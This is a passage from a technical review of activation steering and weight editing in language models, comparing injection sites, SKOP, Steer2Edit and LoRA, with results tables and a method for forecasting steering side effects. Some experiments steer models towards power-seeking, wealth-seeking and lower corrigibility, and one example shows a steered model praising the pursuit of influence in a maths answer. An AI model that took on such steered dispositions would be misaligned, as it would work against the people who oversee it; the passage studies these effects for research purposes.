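| Attention input | 6.0 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 42.7 |
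| Attention input, rotation | 19.5 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 9.8 |
| Residual stream, conditional | 18.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 38.9 | 20.7 |
| Head outputs, adaptive | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 45.4 | 14.1 |
| Weights (LoRA) | 16.8 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 29.0 | 34.2 | 25.3 |
| Queries with SKOP | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.5 | 4.1 |

Steering with fixed vectors cut average accuracy by more than half at every site. Steering queries did less damage than steering the residual stream, but about as much as steering head outputs. Steering attention inputs, which had looked like an easy improvement on the residual stream, had strong effects on the target but caused the largest losses. Most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 15.8% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer.

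The researchers tested the unrelated tasks under harsh conditions. They steered every layer, and every head where the method allows it, at the strength that maximised the target effect. A developer who cares about arithmetic would choose a lower strength.

Milder steering can harm unrelated tasks far less. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), light steering with two of the vectors raised HellaSwag accuracy by up to one point, although steering at extreme strengths lowered it.

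Still, the target effects in *Don't Lose Focus* were not extreme. For the four sites that both studies tested with fixed vectors, its power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility scores are within 0.07 of those that Torop and colleagues reached while allowing at most 3% incoherent answers. Perhaps accuracy collapses at strengths that leave the text coherent, so the 3% limit would have missed the damage. Torop and colleagues also often steered only selected layers and heads, and perhaps steering all of them adds damage without increasing the target effect. Testing their selected heads on the same benchmarks would help to distinguish these explanations.

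Small differences in the second table are weak evidence. GSM8K accuracy was measured on only 100 problems, too few to distinguish 22.5% for queries from 20.6% for head outputs. Steering also had a stronger effect on the target tasks at some sites than at others. On TruthfulQA, for example, the residual stream scored 76.8% and queries 66.1%, so stronger steering may explain part of the residual stream's larger loss on unrelated tasks.

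Accuracy on unrelated tasks depended more on the steering method than on the injection site. With fixed vectors, average accuracy differed by 9.7 points between the best and worst sites. At the head outputs, switching from a fixed vector to the adaptive method reduced the accuracy loss by 19 points. The two methods had similar effects on power-seeking and wealth-seeking, but the adaptive method had a slightly weaker effect on corrigibility and a stronger one on TruthfulQA. At the queries, SKOP reduced the loss by almost 29 points while keeping nearly all of the target effect.

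The comparison leaves out value steering and the combination of query and value steering that did best in the DISCO experiments. Attention-input steering changes both queries and values with one shared strength, and its large losses are a reason to test value steering and the combination before assuming they are safe.

In Gemma 2 9B, the fixed vectors ranked in the same order by average accuracy. Query steering reduced it from 57.0% to 24.8%, while SKOP kept it at 50.0%. It is unclear how much of the target effect SKOP preserved, because ordinary query steering has two different power-seeking scores. It scored 1.93 in the main comparison, where SKOP scored 2.25, but 2.61 in a separate sensitivity test. If 2.61 is used, SKOP kept only 64% of the gain over the unsteered score of 1.62.

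That sensitivity test also suggests that a few directions cause most of the accuracy loss. Removing just two directions in each risky head raised average accuracy from 12.6% to 43.6% and lowered the power-seeking score only from 2.61 to 2.49. Removing 44 directions, the default setting, raised accuracy to 50.0% but lowered the score to 2.25. A developer who needs strong steering might prefer to remove fewer directions.

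### Is rerouting the cause?

SKOP may have protected accuracy only by weakening the steering. To test this, the researchers steered Llama towards truthful answers at a fixed strength of 4 and varied what they added to the 20% of heads with the highest risk. They split each of these heads' steering vectors into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes. They averaged accuracy over HellaSwag and GSM8K.

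| Vector in the risky heads | Vector in the other heads | TruthfulQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original | Original | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| None | Original | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Original, shortened to the kept part's length | Original | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| Kept part | Original | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| Original | None | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Kept part | None | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| Removed part | None | 47.8 | 54.5 |
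| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | None | 52.3 | 28.2 |

Shortening the vectors gave almost the same TruthfulQA score as SKOP, but accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP. SKOP's benefit therefore depends on which directions it removes. Leaving the risky heads unsteered is simpler, but it weakened the target effect more than SKOP did and still gave lower accuracy.

With steering only in the risky heads, the kept part raised the TruthfulQA score by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 8.4 and 29.1 for the original vector. The removed part raised the TruthfulQA score by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 18.4. Lengthening the removed part improved steering but reduced accuracy to 28.2%, and the focus set lost attention more often than under the original vector. These results are good evidence that rerouting causes much of the damage from query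 steering, but they don't explain the losses at other sites, where steering changes more than the queries.

The model's mistakes fit this explanation. In one GSM8K problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. Under power-seeking steering, the model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. At a strength of 5, steering queries lowered accuracy on 100 problems from 75% to 53%, and in 11 answers the model wrongly said that information was missing. These errors can account for at most half of the drop. With SKOP, accuracy was 70% and the model made this mistake only once.

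*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), a study of steered summaries, also found fluent text with wrong facts. As steering strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that fit the steering and only later became repetitive. Summaries from larger models degraded less.

SKOP does not stop the steered behaviour from appearing in unrelated tasks. With SKOP, the model solved the pizza problem, but its answer went on to praise careful spending as a step towards influence and wealth. On the same 100 problems, the average power-seeking score was 2.43 with SKOP, almost as high as the 2.50 for steering without it and far above the 1.15 without steering. Such remarks do not lower GSM8K accuracy, but a user who asked about a tip would count them as a side effect.

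SKOP still helps when the prompts used to find the harmful directions include no maths, but the choice of prompts matters. The full mixture of 4,000 prompts includes 1,000 from GSM8K, which is also one of the tests, and this overlap could have inflated the results. The researchers therefore repeated the TruthfulQA steering with prompts of a single kind. Average accuracy on the four unrelated benchmarks was 52.4% with only instruction prompts and 42.7% with only reading comprehension prompts, compared with 55.5% for the full mixture and 26.6% without SKOP. As few as 250 mixed prompts gave a large improvement.

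### Steering in long contexts

In a longer prompt, an attention head may still need only a few tokens, but there are more irrelevant tokens it could attend to. Because the softmax is exponential, a handful of irrelevant tokens whose keys happen to match the steering vector can take a large share of the attention, and a longer prompt probably contains more of them.

The researchers tested Llama on finding a fact hidden in a long text. They steered it to put its answer in quotation marks, using the mean difference between its activations with and without an instruction to do so. The table gives the percentage of facts it retrieved and, for the steered models, the percentage of answers in the right format. Lengths are in thousands of tokens.

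| Measure | Steering | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Retrieval | Queries | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Retrieval | Attention input | 98.3 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 68.2 | 55.7 |
| Retrieval | Queries with SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| Format | Queries | 88.5 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Format | Attention input | 89.6 | 83.2 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 65.8 |
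| Format | Queries with SKOP | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |

At 16,000 tokens, query steering lowered retrieval accuracy by 25 points and mostly failed to produce the quotation marks. Attention-input steering followed the format better but retrieved even fewer facts. SKOP was slightly worse at the format in short prompts but best at both tasks from 4,000 tokens on. Its retrieval accuracy was still almost 10 points below the unsteered model's.

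This test covers one model and one harmless formatting rule, so the losses from steering a behaviour such as sycophancy could be larger or smaller. A developer whose users paste in long documents should test at those lengths, because shorter tests may miss the loss. At 2,000 tokens, query steering lowered retrieval accuracy by only half a point.

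## Editing the weights of selected components

SKOP trims the steering vector to protect unrelated tasks, but still adds it at every token, whatever the user has asked. A change to the weights can be more selective, because its effect depends on what the changed component is doing. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors to find the attention heads and MLP neurons that write in their direction, then changes the weights those components use to write to the residual stream. The method needs no training, and the edited model runs like any other.

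### From a steering vector to a weight edit

The method starts with a mean-difference vector for every attention output and every MLP output, averaged over the tokens of the model's own answers. Suppose component $i$ turns its input $x_i$ into the output $x_iW_i$, and $v_i$ is the steering vector for the attention or MLP output that the component contributes to. For a head, $W_i$ is its slice of the output projection. For an MLP neuron, which is one element of the MLP's inner vector, $W_i$ is the matching row of $W_d$. The edit adds

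$$\Delta W_i=\lambda_i\,\hat k_i^\top\hat v_i,\qquad \hat v_i=\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert},\qquad \hat k_i=\frac{v_iW_i^\top}{\lVert v_iW_i^\top\rVert}$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that it can only add a multiple of $\hat v_i$ to the output. The multiple is $\lambda_i\,(x_i\cdot\hat k_i)$. Sun and colleagues choose $\hat k_i$ so that the change in what the component writes along the steering vector correlates as closely as possible with what it already writes there. Substituting their choice shows what the edit does to the output $y_i=x_iW_i$:

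$$\hat v_i\cdot\tilde y_i=\left(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert\hat v_iW_i^\top\rVert}\right)\hat v_i\cdot y_i$$

The edit multiplies the part of the output along the steering vector by a constant and leaves the rest of the output alone.

The size $\lambda_i$ depends on how well the component's average output agrees with the steering vector. If $\mu_i$ is the component's average input, then

$$c_i=\cos(v_i,\mu_iW_i),\qquad \lambda_i=\mathrm{sign}(c_i)\,\frac{\max(|c_i|-\rho\eta,\,0)}{\rho(1-\eta)}$$

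This rule maximises the sum of all $c_i\lambda_i$ minus a penalty on the absolute sizes and squares of the edits. A larger $\rho$ raises the penalty, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it falls on the absolute sizes. The absolute-size part of the penalty makes small edits exactly zero. Heads and neurons have separate values of $\rho$.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is positive for candid feedback and negative for flattery, and the second is unrelated to either. The steering vector is (1, 0). With $\rho=0.8$ and $\eta=0.5$, components with scores between −0.4 and 0.4 stay unchanged.

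| Head | Average output | Score $c_i$ | Edit size $\lambda_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0 |
| C | (−3, 4) | −0.60 | −0.5 |

Suppose head A turns an input $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(2x_1,\,x_1+x_2)$. Then $\hat k$ is (1, 0), and the edited head gives $(3x_1,\,x_1+x_2)$. The table compares this with adding the fixed vector (2, 0) to the head's original output.

| Prompt | Head input | Original output | Edited weights | Fixed vector |
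|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for feedback | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) |
| User who wants praise | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both interventions have the same effect on the request for feedback. On the arithmetic problem, the head writes nothing along the steering vector, so the edit has no effect, while the fixed vector is still added at full strength. The third row shows a weakness of the edit. Head A usually writes towards candour, but on this prompt it writes towards flattery, and the edit amplifies that too.

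A weight edit also acts on the tokens of the prompt, and the developer can't simply turn it off between answers.

### Refusal, truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested three behaviours, each in two models: refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreak attacks, preferring true answers on TruthfulQA, and reasoning in fewer tokens. They measured utility as average accuracy on GSM8K, CodeMMLU (programming questions) and CommonsenseQA for the first two behaviours, and as accuracy on four tests of maths, science and code for reasoning. They compared the edits with three kinds of steering: vectors added to every attention and MLP output, Contrastive Activation Addition at one layer, and an adaptive method at the same layer. At equal utility, the edits beat the best of these methods by an average of 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length.

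The table gives results for refusal, in per cent. It includes Inference-Time Intervention and the method from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, which also select small units.

| Model | Intervention | Attacks refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Inference-Time Intervention, 96 heads | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Inference-Time Intervention, 192 heads | 81.8 | 9.0 |
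| Llama 2 7B | Fine-grained steering, 100 MLP units | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fine-grained steering, 2,000 attention units | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 73.9 | 76.6 |
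| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

All three models refused the most attacks when their weights were edited, but only the Qwen model kept its utility. The 70B Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. A developer who could accept fewer refusals might prefer ordinary steering at strength 1.0, which reduced utility by under 4 points.

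The search for settings also favoured the edits. Sun and colleagues tried 125 combinations for the edits in a first pass and then refined the grid for each model, but they tried only 16 settings for Inference-Time Intervention and 32 for fine-grained steering. All four rows for these last two methods use a strength of 5, the lowest in the search, so a weaker setting might have given a better trade-off. Each method also picks its own components, so, as the researchers note, the comparison can't separate the benefit of editing weights from the benefit of choosing better components.

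One test measured a side effect on a closely related behaviour, the refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The 7B Llama model already refused 60.1% of these prompts, and Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%. With ordinary steering at a strength that gave nearly the same rate (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of the attacks, compared with 88.1% with the edits. This is good evidence that the edited model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better than a model steered with a fixed vector.

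The truthfulness results are harder to interpret because a broken model can outscore a working one. The test measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one, so guessing should score about 50%. Steer2Edit raised Llama 3 8B from 40.3% to 53.1%, but a variant that edited every component scored 57.9% while getting nothing right on any of the three utility tests. Some of Steer2Edit's gain may therefore come from weakening the model's preference for popular falsehoods without making it prefer the truth.

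The edit's effect also depended on which model labelled the answers used to compute the truthfulness vector. The first labels came from a Qwen model. When Claude Opus 4.6 relabelled the answers, the edited Llama model scored 50.6% on truthfulness, but its utility was 66.3%, compared with 62.7% with the Qwen labels and 65.8% without any edit. The utility loss in this case seems to have come from the Qwen labels rather than from weight editing itself.

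For reasoning, the edits shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers on MATH-500 from 6,675 tokens to about 4,000. Results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, cast doubt on the claim that accuracy stayed comparable. The edited model scored 44.4% there, compared with 67.5% for a variant of the edit that hardly shortened the reasoning.

### Heads for refusal, neurons for reasoning length

The components that received the largest edits varied by behaviour. For refusal, they were a few attention heads, mostly in later layers. Truthfulness also depended mainly on a few heads, and in Gemma 2 2B most of the edits to them were negative, which weakened heads whose output opposed the truthfulness vector. Changing reasoning length required small edits to many MLP neurons across the layers.

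Sun and colleagues checked this by editing only heads or only neurons. Editing heads alone produced most of the gain in refusal and truthfulness, while editing neurons alone produced most of the reduction in reasoning length. The refusal result agrees with the persona experiments, in which steering attention outputs worked and steering MLP outputs barely did. This agreement gives the developer with the sycophantic model a reason to start with heads, although Steer2Edit has no test of sycophancy. Like the contribution score for persona heads, the score $c_i$ measures direction, not a component's causal effect on the answer.

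Another experiment tests whether input-dependence protects utility by replacing $\hat k_i$ with the direction of the component's average input. The edit then acts on any input that resembles the average, which makes it more like a fixed vector. The table gives the target score followed by utility, both in per cent.

| Model and behaviour | Full method | Average input direction | All components edited |
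|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 88.2 / 28.0 | 87.9 / 21.8 | 0.1 / 6.3 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 73.2 / 40.2 | 77.5 / 34.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 57.0 / 44.4 | 55.8 / 44.7 | 58.0 / 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | 53.1 / 62.7 | 50.4 / 25.3 | 57.9 / 0.0 |

In three of the four models, the less selective edit had a similar effect on the target but reduced utility more. In Llama 3, the difference in utility was 37 points. In Gemma, the fourth model, even editing every component did no harm. The damage in the last column may come from the total size of the change as well as its spread, because removing the threshold also edits every component that the full method leaves alone.

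Fine-tuning all the weights on the same small set of refusals made the models refuse more attacks but also more harmless requests, and utility dropped sharply, especially in Mistral. Rank-one LoRA, trained on the same small sets of examples, hardly changed any of the three behaviours.

### Small weight changes as activation shifts

Any weight change shifts activations, so for a small change we can ask which vector would produce the same shift. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a post by Adila and Cooper on their research group's blog, covers the gated MLP case. They later expanded the argument into the paper that recommends steering the residual stream after the layer.

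With $p=xW_g$ and $u=xW_u$, the inner vector of the MLP is $m=\phi(p)\odot u$ and its output is $mW_d$. Fine-tuning changes all three matrices. To first order, which means ignoring products of small changes, the output shifts by

$$\Delta_{\text{weights}}\approx m\,\Delta W_d+\big[\phi'(p)\odot u\odot(x\,\Delta W_g)+\phi(p)\odot(x\,\Delta W_u)\big]W_d$$

Adding a vector $\delta$ to the MLP's input shifts the output by

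$$\Delta_{\text{input}}\approx\big[\phi'(p)\odot u\odot(\delta W_g)+\phi(p)\odot(\delta W_u)\big]W_d$$

The brackets match if $\delta W_g=x\,\Delta W_g$ and $\delta W_u=x\,\Delta W_u$. A single $\delta$ must satisfy both conditions, and the right-hand sides change with every token. The second formula has no counterpart to the term $m\,\Delta W_d$, so steering before the MLP can reproduce that term only if some $\delta$ happens to push the output in the same direction.

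This limit is stricter for a fixed vector than for one the developer can choose separately for each token. The inner vector of an MLP usually has several times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so $W_d$ can normally produce an output in any direction of the stream. A suitable $\delta$ may well exist for one token, but Adila and Cooper point out that the match has to hold for every token.

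Steering after the MLP avoids the problem, because an addition there can take any value. But a fixed vector still can't reproduce $m\,\Delta W_d$, which varies with the neurons' activations. Steer2Edit's changes to MLP neurons consist entirely of this term. If a neuron has activation 2 on one token and 0 on the next, its edit shifts the first output by twice the change in its row and doesn't change the second. The closest fixed vector shifts both outputs by the average of those two shifts.

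Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compute this kind of average. They train a LoRA adapter for a behaviour, multiply its weight change by a strength $\epsilon$, and measure how fast the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero. Averaging over $M$ prompts gives a steering vector:

$$s=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left.\frac{\partial h_\ell(x_m,\epsilon)}{\partial\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

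The vector differs from the adapter's real effect because the activation may not change linearly with the strength and because its rate of change differs between prompts. Kunda and colleagues bound both errors using the activation's second derivatives.

The experiments covered three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in three small models. A classifier judged whether each text showed the intended style, including when the model had to combine styles. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

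| Style | LoRA adapters | Vector from the adapters | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 74.2 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Bullet points | 94.3 | 63.5 | 42.9 |
| Archaic language | 66.1 | 44.2 | 37.3 |
| Average | 78.2 | 42.6 | 27.4 |

The vector from the adapters did better than the mean difference but lost almost half of the adapters' effect. The loss was largest on analogies, which have to suit the user's question. This fits the idea that a fixed vector cannot reproduce an effect that varies with the input. But the adapters also changed every layer, while the vector was applied at only one, so the table does not show how much each difference contributed to the loss. A version that trained the merged adapters to reduce the two errors raised the average from 42.6% to 46.4%, mostly because of one Qwen model. These figures measure only the intended styles, not unrelated abilities.

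### Before or after the MLP

Adila and Cooper prefer to place an adapter on the residual stream after the layer rather than at the MLP output, because an adapter at the MLP output doesn't read the part of the layer's output that bypasses the MLP through attention and the residual stream. This matters only for adapters that depend on the activation they read, since a fixed vector has the same effect at either site.

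In the extreme case where $W_d$ is zero, the MLP always outputs zero, so an adapter that reads this output can only add the same vector for every input. An adapter after the layer still receives the rest of the residual stream, but it reads the sum and cannot always separate the MLP's contribution. Adila and colleagues prove that a linear adapter after the layer can closely approximate one at the MLP output if the activations at the two points have a similar geometry across examples, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other.

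The finding that the MLP makes up 40–70% of the layer's output supports the argument less than it seems to, because it compares the lengths of activations, while the argument is about how much of the change from fine-tuning each site can reproduce. An adapter that adds to the MLP output could also compensate for changes elsewhere in the layer, if it can compute them from its input.

Weight changes and steering can have different effects even when both are small. If a layer computes $x+F(x)$, a linear adapter after the layer changes $x$ and $F(x)$ together, while a change to the MLP's final matrix affects only $F(x)$. Adila and colleagues therefore trained an adapter and a weight change together, and forced their outputs to be at right angles because they otherwise tended to learn the same thing. On GSM8K, the combination scored 24.4% with Gemma 3 1B, compared with 23.8% for the larger of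 two LoRA adapters, but with Llama 3.2 1B it scored 31.1%, slightly below LoRA alone.

### Trained interventions by site

Three earlier methods train an intervention at a particular site instead of computing it from mean differences. *ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention by a function, a layer and a set of token positions. Its best-known form changes the activation only within a few learned directions, the rows of a matrix $R$:

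$$h\leftarrow h+(hW^\top+b-hR^\top)R$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, both also learned, determine the new values along those directions.

*LoFiT* (2024) first trains a scaling vector for every attention head and uses the results to select the heads that need the strongest intervention. It then trains a fixed vector for each selected head and adds it to the head's output, as Inference-Time Intervention does with mean differences. JoLA, from *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025), is meant for tasks with little training data. It jointly learns where to intervene in attention and what edits to make. In a Llama 3 model, its edits amount to 0.0002% of the parameters.

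Adila and colleagues compared these methods with their own on six tests of reasoning, maths and long inputs. The table shows the difference in average accuracy between each method and full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Method | Site | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | weights | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| ReFT | layer's hidden state | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 | −2.8 |
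| LoFiT | selected head outputs | −7.3 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −9.2 |
| JoLA | learned places in attention | −5.9 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −8.9 |
| One trained vector per layer | residual stream after the layer | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| Rank-one adapter | residual stream after the layer | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −0.9 |

Interventions after the layer look clearly better than those in attention for the two Llama models, and about equal for Qwen. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the gap comes from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. Full fine-tuning reached 86.4% on it, while LoFiT and JoLA scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Perhaps their training failed on that task. Without WinoGrande, LoFiT and JoLA both fall about 3 points short of full fine-tuning, while one trained vector per layer falls about 2 points short.

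The comparison with ReFT may not test the choice of site. Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as steering the MLP output, but ReFT is defined as changing a layer's hidden state immediately after the model computes it, and the later paper by Adila and colleagues also places it in the residual stream. If both methods act there, the difference in scores must come from how their adapters are built and trained. In instruction tuning, where ReFT also steered all layers, it won 10.96% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the linear adapter after the layer won 11.00%. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not separate the effect of the site from the effect of steering every layer.

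An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that good adapters imitate fine-tuning layer by layer. Adila and Cooper took the exact activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its original and fitted the best linear map from activations to these differences. Steering with this map matched the fine-tuned model's outputs no better than ReFT did, yet linear adapters trained directly on a task did well. They may find a different solution to the task, in which case the first-order formulas explain less of their success than the theory implies.

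### Where to put LoRA adapters

LoRA requires a similar choice of site, because a developer can attach its small trainable matrices, called adapters, to attention weights, MLP weights or both. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reported that, in experiments with instruction and reasoning data, LoRA learned best when applied to all weight matrices, especially those of the MLPs. Adapters on attention alone did worse. According to a summary of the report, adapters on the MLPs alone reached the same lowest loss as adapters on both.

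This seems to conflict with Steer2Edit, where edits to attention heads controlled refusal and truthfulness best. But the LoRA experiments measure how well a model learns its training data, not side effects. In the SKOP comparison, LoRA lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks by about 25 points. Training the same behaviour to an equal target effect, first through attention weights and then separately through MLP weights, would show whether adapter placement affects the size of that drop.

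## Side effects when the injection site is held fixed

Researchers who compare injection sites usually compute a new vector for each one, so a difference in results could come from the site or the vector. Several studies from 2026 keep the site fixed and vary the vector or the method. They also measure many more side effects than the site comparisons do, which gives the developer a better idea of what else a vector against sycophancy might change.

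### A matrix of cross-effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards and away from one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 66 others. The behaviours range from using analogies to making the smallest possible change to a piece of code, and several concern safety, such as how strictly a model refuses borderline requests.

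1. For each behaviour, take about 50 pairs of prompts, one that brings the behaviour out and one that suppresses it. Compute the mean difference of the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.
2. Add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. The layer is the same for all behaviours in a model: 16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28.
3. Find the widest range of strengths at which perplexity stays within 20% of normal and the text does not repeat itself too much. Perplexity alone can miss looping text, but the second condition should catch most of it.
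4. At five strengths in this range, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts include ambiguous requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions.
5. Let another model, Gemma 4 31B, rate every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For a steered behaviour $i$, a measured behaviour $j$ and a prompt $p$, the researchers fit a straight line of rating against strength. They average the slopes $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ over all $P$ prompts and multiply by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

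$$M_{ij}=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat\beta_{ijp},\qquad \Delta_{ij}=w_i\,M_{ij}$$

If the average slope is 10 points per unit of strength and the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the cross-effect is 0.4 points. Steering reliably changed the behaviour it targeted for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours in the three models. The researchers count only these as steerable but measure side effects on all 67.

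Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant cross-effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, measured from the strongest suppression to the strongest promotion, so a developer who steers in only one direction should expect about half that. Some effects were much larger, as in these examples from Gemma 3 4B.

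| Steered behaviour | Affected behaviour | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a fix for the user's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Keeping answers minimal | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defences to code | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |

Not all of these side effects are harmful. Few people would object if a vector for analogies also made explanations easier for beginners. Many of the effects also reflect a single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Length alone explains at most 19%, so the pattern also involves what the longer answers contain. But about half of the significant cross-effects lie mostly outside this pattern, so the developer could not remove them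 just by correcting for how elaborate the answers are.

In a small control experiment, Ong and colleagues found that random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This effect is small enough to suggest that the vector's direction matters far more than simply disturbing the layer. The test is mild, however, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to most of what the model uses, whereas a mean difference lies along directions in which real activations vary.

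The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered. The measured behaviour alone accounted for 34–49% of the variation, and the steered behaviour alone for 5–15%. Some behaviours apparently change under almost any meaningful vector. They might change less if the vector were injected at another site, but the experiment used only one layer per model, so it could not test this.

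### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

A developer could try to predict side effects by comparing vectors instead of measuring the effects directly. If the sycophancy vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal vector, subtracting it should leave refusal unchanged. Researchers have used cosine similarity for such checks.

Ong and colleagues tested whether similarity predicts cross-effects by fitting a line to all but one behaviour and applying it to the omitted one, repeating this for each behaviour. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in cross-effects for Gemma 3 4B, 1% for Gemma 3 12B and 19% for Qwen. The best of several refined measures explained 22%, 23% and 19%, respectively. The best measure differed between models, and a developer could identify it only by measuring the cross-effects that the similarity check was supposed to replace.

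One reason is that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity has the same value in both directions, so it can't correctly predict the signs of both effects in these pairs.

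This asymmetry can explain only part of the failure. The researchers calculate that the part of the matrix that no symmetric measure can fit makes up 35–41% of its squared size. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore explain around half of the variance, far more than 23%. Most of the shortfall must have another cause, probably that similarity between two vectors is a poor predictor of how later layers respond to them.

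In an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, the researchers steered each behaviour at its own layer, and similarity between the vectors explained none of the side effects. The experiment also used fewer behaviours and prompts, so the different layers may not be the only reason. Still, developers can't assume that vectors from different layers are comparable.

Low similarity to the refusal vector did not ensure that a steering vector would leave refusal unchanged. Vectors more similar to the refusal vector did not raise refusal more in any of the three models, and the correlations were slightly negative, though compatible with zero. Ong and colleagues also cite *What Can We Actually Steer?*, a multi-behaviour study by Bas and Novak (November 2025), as evidence that vector similarity alone predicts steering outcomes poorly.

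### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no steered text. They collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, record the residual stream at the injection layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge rate the answers. From these data they fit a linear map $W$, which predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which predicts its rating from the later activation. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

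$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector. The map carries it to the later layer, where the probe measures how much of behaviour $j$ it contains.

The forecast can differ between the two directions, as this invented two-dimensional example shows. The vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6 in both directions. The map doubles the second coordinate. The probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.5) and the probe for uncertainty is (0.5, 1).

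| Steered behaviour | Vector at the later layer | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 1.6) | −0.2 | 1.9 |

Each vector promotes its own behaviour, but thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure while uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness. This is the pattern in Gemma 3 4B.

The next table shows how well different methods ranked a vector's side effects without having seen any of that vector's effects. The numbers are rank correlations with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours for which the probes worked well on ordinary text.

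| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
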